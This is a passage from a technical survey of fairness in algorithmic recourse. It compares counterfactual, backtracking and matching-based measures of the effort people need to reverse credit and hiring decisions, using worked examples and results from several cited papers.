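A bigger problem is that the dataset doesn't reliably record sex. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, explains that a single code covers both single men and women who are not single, so it is impossible to determine the sex of everyone with that code. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes experiments that extract sex from the original release as "noisy at best". The problem affects the ratios of 3 and 1.3, as well as Ustun and colleagues' comparison of men and women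 in the same data.

The credit amounts are real sums transformed with an unknown formula, so a difference of 800 has no clear meaning in money. The loans are also old, dating from 1973 to 1975. Everyone in the data received a loan, so the "rejected" applicants are only people whom a model classes as risky.

### What the experiments left untested

Every rejected person had recourse in both experiments, so the recourse discrepancy was always zero and never affected a verdict. This happened because Raimondi and colleagues used linear equations and set no strict bounds on the changes, so a large enough change in a feature could make up any shortfall. The algorithm would count a change as recourse even if an applicant had to wait until the age of 110 to achieve it.

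*Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) proposes a method for finding people who have no recourse under realistic limits on how their attributes can change. It uses only indisputable limits, such as those evident from a description of the data. Since real people face further obstacles, the method can show that a model leaves some people without recourse, but it cannot show that everyone has recourse. Similarly, the recourse discrepancy may be zero only because the auditor left out the limits that matter.

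The causal model made no difference to the reported ratios either. With linear equations, a logistic regression and no bounds, the way to raise the score with the least effort is the same for everyone, and each person's effort is their shortfall multiplied by a constant. Causal effects change the constant, which cancels out of the ratio. Rounding ages to whole years would change this slightly. In the earlier example with X₁ + X₂, people who are short by 3 and by 6 need efforts of 2 and 4 with the causal effect, and 3 and 6 without it, so the ratio is 2 in both cases. Gupta and colleagues' plain distance from the decision boundary would have produced the same ratios as the causal method.

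Causal effects would matter if they differed between groups. Suppose that a man and a woman are both 3 short of the boundary, and that each unit increase in X₁ raises X₂ by 0.5 for him but only 0.25 for her. He needs to raise X₁ by 2, and she needs to raise it by 3/1.25 = 2.4, so she needs 1.2 times as much effort. Bounds could have a similar effect if they kept some people from taking the route that requires the least effort.

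Such a gap is only as credible as the causal model behind it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) takes the model as given and leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses recourse when the graph is ambiguous.

### Why people treated unfairly can need less effort

Raimondi and colleagues also checked whether the predictor was counterfactually fair to each person. In both datasets, people whom the predictor treated unfairly in this sense had considerably lower recourse costs than the others.

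In the simulated data, the people whose rejection depended on their protected attribute needed the least effort because they were already close to the cutoff. Changing A from 0 to 1 adds 2 to a person's score, so only rejected people within 2 points of the cutoff can have a twin whom the predictor accepts. For example, a protected person who is short by 0.5 has an accepted twin, whereas one who is short by 3 has a twin who is still short by 1.

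Von Kügelgen and colleagues had already proved that a counterfactually fair predictor can still require unequal effort. The simulated data illustrate this with two people who have the same 2-point disadvantage. By the standard of counterfactual fairness, the person who is short by 0.5 is treated unfairly but the person who is short by 3 is not, even though the second person has to make up six times as much.

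## Can effort be compared without imagining a change of race or sex?

Raimondi and colleagues checked their simulated data for counterfactual fairness by changing A from 0 to 1. The same calculation is just as easy when A stands for race or sex, but it is less clear what the result describes. Bynum and colleagues avoid changing A by measuring required effort with backtracking counterfactuals.

### Why changing race in a model is difficult

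An interventional counterfactual replaces one equation in a causal model and leaves the others unchanged. This requires the variable to be modular, meaning that outside influence on its equation does not change the other equations, and vice versa. Income is plausibly modular, since an employer can give someone a raise without changing how much of each extra dollar that person saves.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* why it may not be possible to change race alone. Suppose a researcher changes a job applicant's race from Black to white but keeps the name Jamal and the degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. The name and the degree would no longer have the same social meaning. If norms about names and schools are part of what race is, nobody can change race and leave those norms untouched. Mossé and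 colleagues trace this argument to Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu, who conclude that causal models cannot represent how race explains worse treatment.

Bynum and colleagues have milder doubts about interventions on race, but backtracking avoids the problem in either case. It does not replace any equations, so it does not require any variable to be modular.

### How to compute a backtracking counterfactual

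Backtracking adds to the causal model a second copy of its background factors U, written U\*, and a rule that relates the copy to the original:

P_B(U\* | U)

This rule, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call the backtracking conditional in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, gives each alternative set of background conditions a probability that depends on the actual ones. The calculation then has three steps:

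1. Multiply P(U) by P_B(U\* | U) to get a joint distribution, and keep only the pairs in which U produces the observed facts and U\* produces the different outcome.
2. Sum over U, which leaves a distribution over U\* alone.
3. Put U\* through the unchanged equations to find the values of the other variables.

In the earlier example, an applicant had schooling 1, income 2 and savings 2, and many different background conditions could explain an income of 3. The backtracking conditional settles how to weigh them. Suppose that each alternative background factor follows a bell curve centred on its actual value, and let r be the variance allowed to the schooling factor U₁ divided by the variance allowed to U₂, the other source of income. The average answers are

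schooling\* = 1 + r/(1 + r)

savings\* = 3 + r/(1 + r)

If both factors vary equally, r is 1, and the averages are 1.5 for schooling and 3.5 for savings. If the schooling factor has three times the variance of the other, the averages are 1.75 and 3.75. As r approaches zero, the averages approach 1 and 3, the same values as under an intervention.

### Mutable factors and the opportunity set

Bynum and colleagues divide the background factors into mutable ones, M, which a person can change, and immutable ones, N. For someone whose present values are m and n, their standard backtracking conditional is

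P_B(U\* | M = m, N = n) = P_M(M\*) × δ_n(N\*)

P_M is the distribution of the mutable factors in the whole population, and δ_n puts all the probability on n. The immutable factors therefore keep their values, while the mutable ones get new random values that don't depend on their old ones. Bynum and colleagues call this rule non-informative. They use it because they want to establish which changes are possible before considering how difficult those changes are. Users can substitute another rule as long as it keeps the immutable factors fixed.

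Von Kügelgen and colleagues had mentioned redrawing all the background factors as one option, but called it an "extreme view" because it makes what would have happened independent of what did happen. They considered it more intuitive to give a higher probability to alternatives close to the actual conditions.

The user also chooses an opportunity set, S, of mutable variables that represent a person's chances of getting the outcome. For a job, S might contain the relevant qualifications. It can include both observed variables and background factors.

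A simple algorithm estimates effort by inferring each person's background factors, drawing many alternatives and running each one through the model. The draws that lead to the other decision show what the person's opportunity set could look like under that decision.

### The definitions of effort

Definition 9 in the paper gives the effort that one person needs:

L( s, P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) )

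Here y is the person's present decision, y\* is the other decision, x is the person's features, a is their protected attribute, and s is the present value of the opportunity set. S\* is the alternative value of the opportunity set, so the long expression is the distribution of S\* over the draws that produce y\*. L is a cost function that gives the distance between s and this distribution as a single number.

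Definition 10 applies the same idea to a group g and calls the result the group-level counterfactual effort, GCE:

GCE(g) = L( P(S | Ŷ = y, G = g), P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, Ŷ = y, G = g) )

G is the characteristic that defines the groups, and it can be the protected attribute. The distribution of S describes the group members who now receive y. The distribution of S\* describes the draws that would give them y\*. People whose draws give y\* more often have more weight in the distribution of S\*, and someone whose draws never give y\* has none.

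Definition 11, group-level equality of effort, requires every two groups to have the same GCE:

GCE(g) = GCE(g′)

The paper has no matching criterion for individuals, because it leaves open whose effort would be a fair baseline for one person's.

These quantities differ from the required effort r(x), the least effort that any working change takes. Definition 9 measures the distance to every change that works, weighted by how often the draws produce it.

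### A hiring rule worked through

Bynum and colleagues illustrate their approach with an openly discriminatory employer:

Ŷ = 1 if A = 1 or X > 0

Everyone in the majority group (A = 1) gets a job offer, but minority applicants get one only if their qualifications, X, exceed zero. X follows a standard normal distribution.

Suppose a minority applicant has X = −1. Let X be mutable, A be immutable, S contain only X, and L be the average distance from her present X. Half of the new values drawn for her are above zero, and those average √(2/π), or about 0.80. Her expected move is therefore 0.80 + 1 = 1.80, although a move of just over 1 would get her the job.

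| Present X | Smallest sufficient move | Expected move under the redraw |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.80 |
| −2 | 2 | 2.80 |

The redraw adds about 0.80 to every rejected applicant's effort, which leaves the differences between applicants unchanged but shrinks the ratios. Measured by the smallest sufficient move, the applicant at −1 needs ten times as much effort as the applicant at −0.1. Measured by the expected move, she needs only twice as much. An auditor who compares groups by a ratio, as Raimondi and colleagues do, would therefore find a much smaller gap with the redraw.

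The expected move also depends on the backtracking conditional. To illustrate this hiring rule, Bynum and colleagues draw the new X from a bell curve centred on the applicant's present X, with a standard deviation of 1. For the applicant at −1, the successful draws average about 0.53, so her expected move is 1.53. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 1.19. The expected move approaches 1 as the curve narrows.

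Group-level effort is harder to evaluate. Rejected minority applicants have an average X of −0.80 and their successful draws average 0.80, a difference of 1.60. The majority group has no rejected applicants, so P(S | Ŷ = 0, A = 1) is undefined, and so is that group's effort. The opposite move, from an offer to a rejection, is also hard to compare because no value of X would make this employer reject a majority applicant, so there are no draws of S\* to measure.

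Definition 11 therefore cannot be applied to this obvious case of discrimination unless the auditor adopts a convention. One convention sets the majority's effort to zero, since none of its members needs to change anything, which gives a gap of 1.60. Another leaves out groups with no rejected members, but the employer would then pass because only one group would remain. The companion criterion of equal opportunity does detect the discrimination, because majority applicants can get an offer with any value of X, while minority applicants need a value above zero.

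### Changes that the predictor ignores

Suppose the opportunity set also contains a language score, W, which follows its own standard normal distribution and does not affect the employer's decision. The redraw also gives W a new value, and the cost function adds the distance between the old and new values to the total.

For a minority applicant with X = −1 and W = 0, the language score adds 0.80 to the expected move, for a total of 2.6. For another with X = −1 and W = 2, it adds about 2.0, for a total of 3.8. Both applicants need the same improvement in X and no change in W, but the one with the better language score appears to need almost 50% more effort.

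An auditor can avoid this by leaving W out of S. But S represents the auditor's view of opportunity, not the variables a predictor uses. An auditor who compares several predictors may want to use the same S for all of them, as Bynum and colleagues do in their experiments.

### Two simulated applicant pools

The experiments concern age discrimination in hiring. Each applicant has age-related circumstances, Z_A, which are immutable, and other circumstances unrelated to age, Z_A′, which are mutable. These produce two qualifications, X₁ and X₂, and a measure of success in the job, Y:

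| Variable | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Z_A′ + noise | 2Z_A + Z_A′ + noise |
| X₂ | 3Z_A′ + noise | 3Z_A′ + noise |
| Y | X₁ + X₂ + 2Z_A + Z_A′ − 1 + noise | X₁ + X₂ + 2Z_A + Z_A′ − 2 + noise |

Z_A averages 0 in the group with A = 0 and 0.5 in the group with A = 1. In Scenario 1, both age groups have the same distribution of qualifications. In Scenario 2, the group with A = 1 averages one point higher in X₁ because of unequal circumstances, such as better access to training.

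Bynum and colleagues trained several linear regressions on datasets of 500 applicants. Each regression used a different subset of the variables, never including A, and a prediction above zero counted as favourable. S was {X₁, X₂, Z_A′} throughout. The cost function was the maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, which does not account for which changes people find difficult.

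The effort needed to reverse a decision varied widely between individuals, and it was higher in Scenario 2 than in Scenario 1. At the group level, Scenario 1 often required more effort, even for the same model. This can happen because the distance between two distributions is not the average of the individual distances. In both scenarios, the age group with A = 0 typically needed more effort than the other group to change its outcome.

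That last result covers moves from rejection to acceptance and from acceptance to rejection. A rejected applicant who needs a large change to get an offer bears a burden, but an accepted applicant who would lose the job only after a large change is secure. To audit only for burdens, a user can choose a cost function that ignores moves from acceptance to rejection.

The paper plots these efforts without printing their values, and it applies the effort definitions only to simulated data. Its evidence therefore shows that individual and group measures can disagree, but not how often they do in practice.

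### Why the results on opportunity do not carry over to effort

The paper's most striking result is that even a random predictor can be unfair. It concerns Definition 7, equality of counterfactual opportunity:

P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*)

This condition requires the values of the opportunity set that would go with a given decision to have the same distribution for one person as for the whole population. No predictor met it in Scenario 2. X₁ depends partly on Z_A, which stays fixed, so the applicants' possible values of X₁ differ whatever the employer decides. Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness would require changing the process that produced the unequal qualifications.

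Suppose the employer decides by tossing a coin, the background factors are independent of one another, and the mutable ones have the same distribution in every age group. The redraw then leaves each group's distribution of S unchanged, so GCE is zero for every group and the coin toss satisfies equality of effort (Definition 11). Definition 9 still assigns individual applicants a positive effort, because the redraw gives them new values, even though no change in their qualifications could affect the toss.

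The only experiment with real data also concerns Definition 7. It used 5,000 records from a survey of American law students to predict first-year grades, with race as the protected attribute. When S contained only the background factors behind the students' admission test scores and earlier grades, a random predictor and a counterfactually fair one both met the condition. When S also contained the test score itself, no predictor did. The result therefore depended on whether the user considered racial differences in test scores acceptable.

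### Who decides what is immutable?

Bynum and colleagues describe their criteria as the first based on counterfactuals that do not require interventions on protected characteristics. Formally, the criteria do avoid such interventions, since A keeps its value and every equation stays in place. But the user still has to decide which of a person's circumstances count as mutable, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

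The simulation divides circumstances into Z_A and Z_A′ by assumption. If a real applicant's name, accent, neighbourhood and school help to constitute race, giving the applicant a different school while holding race fixed raises the same problem as changing Jamal's race while keeping his name. The redraw also takes mutable factors from the whole population, which makes sense only if they are independent of the immutable ones. Where schools are segregated, it would draw a Black applicant's school from the whole population's mix, as if race had no connection with schooling.

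The division can change the measured effort in an unexpected direction. In the hiring example, suppose X is the sum of personal preparation and access to training, which are independent and each have variance 0.5. A minority applicant has 0 for preparation and −1 for access, so her X is −1.

| What the auditor treats as mutable | Draws that get the job | Expected move | Smallest sufficient move |
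|---|---|---|---|
| Access and preparation | 50% | 1.80 | 1 |
| Preparation only | 8% | 1.32 | 1 |

Treating her poor access to training as immutable makes a job offer much less likely but lowers her measured effort. Few draws now succeed, and most of those that do end up just above the cutoff. Definition 9 leaves out the failed draws, so her measured effort does not reflect the extra difficulty. An auditor could report the share of successful draws alongside the measured effort.

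Mossé and colleagues offer another response to the problem of modularity. They treat race as a higher-level description of many lower-level attributes, much as red is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. Changing race in the model then means changing some of the attributes that constitute it. This fits a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The user must state which attributes constitute race, and Mossé and colleagues accept that different choices lead to different verdicts about discrimination. Their approach and backtracking both require a judgement about which attributes belong with race, but use it for different purposes.

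Which variables a person can change may also differ from person to person. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) distinguishes hard constraints, which determine what an individual can change, from soft ones, which reflect how easy the individual finds each change. A parent of young children may be unable to work the extra hours that a colleague could. If more women than men are in this position, using a single list of mutable variables for everyone would hide a difference in effort between women and men.

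### Backtracking and intervention

In *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee prove that if a model is invertible, meaning that the observed variables determine every background factor, the interventional counterfactual is always one of the backtracking solutions. In the schooling example, it is the solution in which only U₂ changes. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) can likewise allow or forbid backtracking, depending on which variables it holds fixed.

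The connection can fail when a model is not invertible. In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) checked whether the results of interventions were possible under the unchanged equations of three simulated models. All were possible in one model, 88% in another, and none in the third, which had ten variables. An intervention can therefore describe a person whom the model's unchanged equations could not produce.

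Backtracking has a different weakness as a measure of effort. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that it gives the same answers for any two models whose equations have the same solutions, even if the causal arrows differ. Suppose training and test scores always rise together. Training might raise the scores, or a shared background factor, such as motivation, might produce both. Taking a course would help an applicant only in the first case, but backtracking gives the same results in both.

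This makes backtracking less demanding, since the user needs to know less about causes, but also less suitable for telling people what to do. Von Kügelgen and colleagues favour interventional counterfactuals for recourse, and backtracking for understanding or contesting a decision. By that standard, Definition 9 measures how different an applicant's circumstances would have been if the decision had been different. It also measures what she would have to do, but only if she can bring those circumstances about.

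Fatemi and colleagues try to make backtracking results more useful as advice by minimising

d_X(x, x′) + λ × d_U(u, u′)

The first term is the distance between the person's present and alternative features, the second is the distance between the background factors, and λ sets their relative weight. They tested the method on the German Credit data with a 24-year-old whom a model classed as high-risk and whose recorded gender was female:

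| Method | Age | Amount of credit | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present features | 24 | 4,308 | 48 |
| Interventional recourse | 24 | 4,308 | 32.8 |
| Distance between background factors only | 27.2 | 2,727 | 35.7 |
| Both distances, λ = 1.2 | 24 | 3,736 | 33.3 |

Fatemi and colleagues kept gender fixed because they considered advice to change it useless, but they let age vary. The method that used only background factors therefore made the applicant three years older. As in the work of Bynum and colleagues, fixing the protected attribute was the researchers' choice rather than a requirement of backtracking.

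### The shortest move instead of a redraw

Liu and colleagues replace the backtracking conditional with a rule from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Let μ be the distribution of background factors that fit what is known about a person. Among all distributions q that contain only background conditions with the desired outcome, they choose the one that minimises

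W₂²(μ, q)

This is the average squared distance the probability has to move. They prove that the solution moves each possible set of background factors to the nearest set that produces the outcome.

Applied to the hiring rule, this method moves the applicant at X = −1 only to the cutoff, so her effort is 1 instead of 1.80. (Strictly, a nearest point exists only if the employer accepts X = 0.) Her language score stays the same, because changing it would add distance without helping her reach the cutoff. The shortest move avoids both distortions that the redraw introduces.

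Liu and colleagues also prove that some backtracking conditional would give the same answer as their method, so the method is compatible with the original theory, but that conditional may have to differ for each person and each question. To show how much the usual approach depends on the choice of conditional, they varied how strongly a bell-shaped conditional favours nearby alternatives. Between the weakest and strongest settings, the distance moved fell from 2.57 to 0.15 in one simulated model and from 2.21 to 0.07 in another.

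Optimal transport still needs a scale for comparing changes in different background factors. It counts a unit of every factor equally, although a unit of schooling and a unit of luck may have nothing in common. Liu and colleagues call their objective a modelling choice, and they test it on simulated models without comparing protected groups. The objective also doesn't specify which factors are immutable, or what effort to assign to a group with no rejected members.

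### Limiting which factors may change

De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, separate two choices that a backtracking conditional combines. One is which background factors may change, which they call the scope, and the other is how likely each permitted change is. In the schooling example, a scope that contains every factor lets U₃ vary, which makes savings more uncertain even though U₃ has no effect on income. Taking U₃ out of the scope removes the extra uncertainty. If the scope contains only U₃, income cannot reach 3, so the question has no answer.

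They applied the method to 200 people in the Adult data for whom a classifier predicted a low income. The table shows the average chance that a draw reverses the prediction, first when the new values are independent of the old ones and then when the two are strongly correlated.

| Background factors that may change | Independent draws | Strongly correlated draws |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 7.6% | 3.2% |
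| Education, type of employer, hours and occupation | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| All factors | 8.9% | 5.1% |

The strength of the correlation mattered more here than the scope did. De Aguas and Jullum point out that data on what actually happened cannot identify the right strength. Researchers have to justify a choice on scientific grounds or report results for a range of values.

The experiment also shows that a feature can change even when its own background factor is held fixed. When only the education factor could change, the average probability that working hours rose was still 77% in the draws that reversed the prediction, and the probability that occupation changed was 63%, because both features depend on education in the model. Treating a feature as immutable therefore requires fixing the background factors of its causes as well as its own.

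Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, suggests that a practical way to choose the backtracking conditional is to treat it as a policy that changes people's circumstances. A company might subsidise home offices or offer flexible childcare, and each policy would make some changes in employees' lives more likely than others. For the hiring rule, the conditional could describe how a particular training programme affects applicants' qualifications. Definition 9 would then measure how far an applicant moves when the programme gets her the job.

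Peña warns that such averages cover only people whose circumstances change in the specified way, and that policies may differ in how many people they reach. This matters for effort, as the case of the applicant with poor access to training shows. A programme that improved only her preparation would give her an 8% chance of the job and an expected move of 1.32. Improving her access as well would raise her chance to 50%, but would require more effort by Definition 9.

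## Whose effort should an individual's be compared with?

A predictor that requires 3 units of effort from an applicant may be fair or unfair to her, depending on whose effort hers is compared with. Bynum and colleagues leave that choice to the context. For their related criterion of equal opportunity, they mention several possible comparators: the whole population, people who received the same prediction, people with the same features, and members of another group. Researchers who study effort have mostly compared individuals with either matched people from the other group or their counterfactual twins. An auditor could also skip the comparison and set a fixed limit on the effort that a predictor may require of anyone.

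### The comparators in one model

Suppose a lender adds up two scores, one for employment history (X₁) and one for savings (X₂), and approves anyone with a total of at least 10:

X₁ := 4 + 2A + U₁

Ŷ = 1 if X₁ + X₂ ≥ 10

Belonging to the group with A = 1 adds 2 points to X₁ and has no effect on X₂. Raising either score by a point takes one unit of effort, and neither score affects the other.

An applicant with A = 0 has X₁ = 4 and X₂ = 3. Her total is 7, so she needs 3 more points. An applicant with A = 1 and the same scores also needs 3. The first applicant's twin shares her background factor, U₁ = 0, so the twin has X₁ = 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 and a total of 9, and needs only 1 more point.

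The other comparators depend on who else applies. Suppose that the two groups are equally large, and that U₁ and X₂ follow independent bell curves with a variance of 1, centred on 0 and 4. The results are then:

| Comparator | Required effort | Applicant's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with A = 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Counterfactual twin | 1 | 2 |
| Average rejected applicant with A = 1 | 1.13 | 1.87 |
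| Average rejected applicant in both groups | 1.84 | 1.16 |
| Average applicant, counting accepted people as 0 | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| Fixed ceiling of 2 | 2 | 1 above the ceiling |

The applicant, the lender and the cost function are the same in every row.

### Why exact matching can miss a gap

The gap in the first row has to be zero. If the predictor ignores A and both groups have the same costs and options, nothing in the formula for required effort depends on A, so two people with the same features x need the same effort, however unequal their groups are.

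A gap in effort between exact matches may therefore arise because the predictor uses A, because a change is harder or impossible for one group, or because the side effects of a change differ between groups. For example, if the lender required 11 points from applicants with A = 0, the applicant would need 4 more points and her match would still need 3.

This makes matching a good test for direct discrimination. It also compares the applicant with real people, whose records a court can inspect, and it requires no model of how race or sex affects anyone's features.

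The weakness of matching is that it doesn't adjust the features for the effect of A. The applicant's U₁ of 0 is average. Her match has the same X₁ even though having A = 1 adds 2 points, so his U₁ must be −2, and only 2.3% of people have a value that low. Matching has therefore paired a typical member of the disadvantaged group with a member of the other group whose U₁ is unusually low.

The twin comparison includes the 2-point disadvantage, so it gives a gap of 2. An auditor who reports both results can see that the whole gap comes from the difference in employment history and none of it from the lender's rule. Whether a lender should be held responsible for such a difference is a separate question about unequal circumstances.

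### Rejected applicants, the population and a ceiling

Comparing an applicant with everyone else the predictor rejected is practical because each of them has a required effort and the auditor can find them without a causal model. But in this model 65% of the rejected applicants have A = 0, so most of the comparison group shares the applicant's disadvantage. This is why her gap is 1.16 against all rejected applicants but 1.87 against those with A = 1.

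Comparing each person with the whole population holds everyone to the same standard, which helps an auditor find the people who need the most effort. But above-average effort is weak evidence of discrimination. Someone with A = 1, X₁ = 6 and X₂ = 1 also needs 3 points and has the same gap of 1.69, because of low savings that have nothing to do with A. The auditor also has to decide how to count accepted people, who need no effort.

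A lender could equalise effort by making it enormous for everyone. Comparisons between people cannot detect this, and only an absolute ceiling on effort would rule it out. But a ceiling of 3 would pass both the applicant and her twin, although the applicant needs three times as much effort as her twin. Any particular ceiling is also hard to justify.

The closest published measure is the recourse discrepancy of Raimondi and colleagues, which compares the share of rejected people in each group who have feasible recourse. If an auditor treats every change above 2 points as infeasible, 46% of the rejected applicants with A = 0 have recourse, compared with 84% of those with A = 1. A ceiling used this way does reveal the inequality between the groups.

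### When the twin is already accepted

Now suppose the applicant has X₂ = 5. Her total is 9, so she needs 1 point. Her twin has a total of 11 and gets the loan, so there is no required effort to compare with hers.

One solution is to count the twin's effort as zero, which gives a gap of 1. This is smaller than the gap of 2 when she had X₂ = 3 and the twin was also rejected, even though group membership now decides whether she gets the loan. An applicant only 0.1 points short would have a gap of 0.1, so ranking people by their gaps would put some of the clearest cases of unfair decisions at the bottom. A ratio would not work because it would require dividing by zero.

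We could also count the twin's surplus of 1 point as an effort of −1. The gap is then 2 in both cases, but a surplus is not really effort. Leaving out pairs in which only the twin is accepted would remove exactly the people whose rejection depends on their group. It seems clearer to report these rejections separately, as violations of counterfactual fairness, and to compare efforts only when both the person and the twin are rejected.

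Raimondi and colleagues present matched neighbours as a way around the problem, since neighbours still provide a comparison when the twin has been accepted. In this model, however, an exact match with X₁ = 4 and X₂ = 5 also needs 1 point, so the gap is zero even though the person would have had the loan with A = 1.

### Matched people and twins in data

Discrimination law faces a similar choice. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish a comparator with all else equal from one with appropriate adjustments. In their example, a university that considers only publications refuses tenure to Clara, who has 12 papers. It also refuses Mike, who has the same number, so comparing Clara with him suggests no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that parenthood reduces women's academic output more than men's. If parenthood reduced her output by about six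 papers, the better comparator may be Vincent, who has 18 papers and gets tenure.

Álvarez and Ruggieri accept both comparators. They think the unadjusted one can help uncover direct discrimination and is sometimes the only one available. They argue for the adjusted one on the grounds that non-discrimination law, at least in the European Union, aims to change unequal conditions and not only to ensure the same treatment within them.

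They tested both methods on data about 21,790 law school applicants, using an invented admission rule that depends only on a weighted sum of earlier grades and a test score. The unadjusted method is ordinary situation testing, which matches each non-white applicant with the most similar white and non-white applicants. The adjusted method picks the white applicants who are most similar to the applicant's white twin. If the non-white matches are rejected at any higher rate than the white matches, the case counts as possible discrimination.

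| Protected attribute | Neighbours in each set | Cases, unadjusted | Cases, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 25 | 40 | 296 |
| Race | 50 | 61 | 337 |
| Race | 500 | 108 | 605 |
| Sex | 25 | 117 | 106 |
| Sex | 50 | 229 | 253 |
| Sex | 500 | 492 | 605 |

With 50 neighbours, the adjusted method finds more than five times as many cases for race but only about 10% more for sex, because race affects the weighted sum much more than sex does in the causal model. In that model, being non-white lowers the test score by 4.64 points and the grade average by 0.22, so a white twin's weighted sum is about 2 points higher. The cutoff is 20.8. Changing a woman's sex raises the sum by less than 0.2.

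The admission rule uses only the two features on which the unadjusted method matches people, so that method would find no cases if every neighbour were an exact match. The cases it finds must therefore come from inexact matches, which fits the increase from 40 to 108 as the sets grow. The experiment compares decisions rather than efforts, but a twin with a higher score would also need less effort to be admitted.

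The adjusted method combines the two approaches by using a model to determine what the twin looks like and then comparing the individual with real people. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez, 2025) extends it to people with several protected attributes. Testing for race and sex separately missed discrimination based on the combination of the two. An auditor who uses twins therefore also has to decide whether a Black woman's twin is a white woman, a Black man or a white man.

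In the German Credit dataset, the choice of comparison group also mattered for effort. The cost ratio more than doubled when Raimondi and colleagues compared people only with near neighbours instead of the whole dataset. It stayed above 1.2 for every neighbourhood size, so the choice changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

The simulated data showed the opposite change, as expected of a predictor that ignores A, because closer matches should need more similar amounts of effort. In the German data, the model may have used sex directly, or the smaller neighbourhoods may have contained too few rejected people for reliable averages.

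### A group criterion and an individual one

The most detailed study of twins and effort is *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, in which von Kügelgen and colleagues define one criterion for groups and another for individuals. Let r(v) be the required effort of a person with features and group v, with causal side effects taken into account. The group gap is the largest difference between the averages of any two groups, counting only rejected people:

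Δ_cost = max over a, a′ of | average r in group a − average r in group a′ |

The individual gap is the largest difference between any person and any of their twins:

Δ_ind = max over people v and groups a of | r(v) − r(v_a) |

Recourse is fair by either criterion if the gap is zero. The individual gap is a maximum over people, so a predictor fails the individual criterion if even one person's twin needs a different amount of effort.

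Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a predictor can satisfy the group criterion without satisfying the individual one. In their example, a fair coin sets each person's single feature. Heads gives a 1 in one group and a 0 in the other, and tails does the reverse. The predictor accepts people with a 1. It rejects half of each group, and every rejected person needs to raise the feature by 1, so the gap in effort between the groups is zero. But each rejected person would have been accepted with the same coin flip in the other group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues count the effort in that case as zero and call this maximally unfair to individuals.

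A second example separates fair predictions from fair recourse. It adds a causal model to the case of the two groups, here credit card applicants, whose incomes differ only in spread:

X := (2 − A)U

where U follows a standard bell curve and the predictor accepts positive values of X. Changing A doubles or halves a person's distance from the cutoff but never moves anyone across it. The predictor is therefore counterfactually fair, in addition to having equal acceptance and error rates. But a rejected person with A = 0 who is 2 units short has a twin who is only 1 unit short.

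Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that requiring people in one group to work harder than similar people in the other to reach the same goal violates equality of opportunity in the philosophical sense of a level playing field. Fairness criteria for predictions miss this problem because they treat people as unable to change.

### What the simulations found

They also prove that a predictor is individually fair if it uses only features that A does not affect, and if the available actions and the effort they take do not depend on A. Everyone then needs as much effort as their twin. In the lending model, a lender who looked only at savings would meet this condition. The condition on actions can fail, for instance if a law or social pressure keeps one group out of certain jobs.

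To test this, von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated several populations with three features and trained different predictors on 500 people from each. They measured the gaps on 50 rejected people from each group. In one population the features were

X₁ := 0.5A + U₁

X₂ := U₂

X₃ := 0.5(A + X₁ − X₂) + U₃

with A equal to −1 or 1. A good outcome became more likely as X₁ − X₂ + X₃ rose. The results for this population were:

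| Predictor | Accuracy | Group gap | Individual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with all features and A | 89.5% | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| Logistic regression without A | 89.5% | 0.57 | 2.11 |
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 66.8% | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression with X₂ only | 67.3% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression with X₂, U₁ and U₃ | 89.5% | 0.77 | 0.00 |

Leaving out A did not help. Gupta and colleagues' method, which equalises average distances from the decision boundary, reduced both gaps but lost much of the accuracy. Using only X₂ removed the individual gap but lost a similar amount of accuracy. In another population, where the outcome depended nonlinearly on the features, using only X₂ lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 58.4%.

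The predictor in the last row seems to combine equal effort for twins with full accuracy, but it uses the true background factors, which nobody can observe outside a simulation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore describe its accuracy as an upper bound. The predictor also gave everyone fewer ways to get accepted. According to the paper's appendix, people could act only on X₂, whereas the ordinary predictors let them act on all three features.

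Its group gap of 0.77 is puzzling because the background factors have the same distribution in both groups. If everyone needs the same effort as their twin, the group averages should be equal. The gap must come from the small samples or some detail of the experiment, so it is not evidence that the two criteria conflict here.

Errors in the causal model also affect the measured gaps. In a population with nonlinear links between features, the true individual gap for a logistic regression was 2.41. A linear estimate of the causal model gave 3.77, and a more flexible estimate gave 2.32. The errors had no consistent direction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think underestimates are the greater problem in practice, presumably because they can hide unfairness.

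### Twins in the Adult data

Von Kügelgen and colleagues ran a test on real data, the Adult census records, with three protected attributes: sex, nationality (American or not) and age (under 38 or not). These define eight groups. The predictor did not use the protected attributes and was 78.4% accurate. For ten rejected people from each group, the researchers calculated the recourse that required the least effort for the person and for each of the seven twins.

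The group gap was 33.32. Individuals differed from their twins by 24.32 on average and by 61.53 at most. The largest difference concerned a married non-American woman in the older group who worked 25 hours a week without pay:

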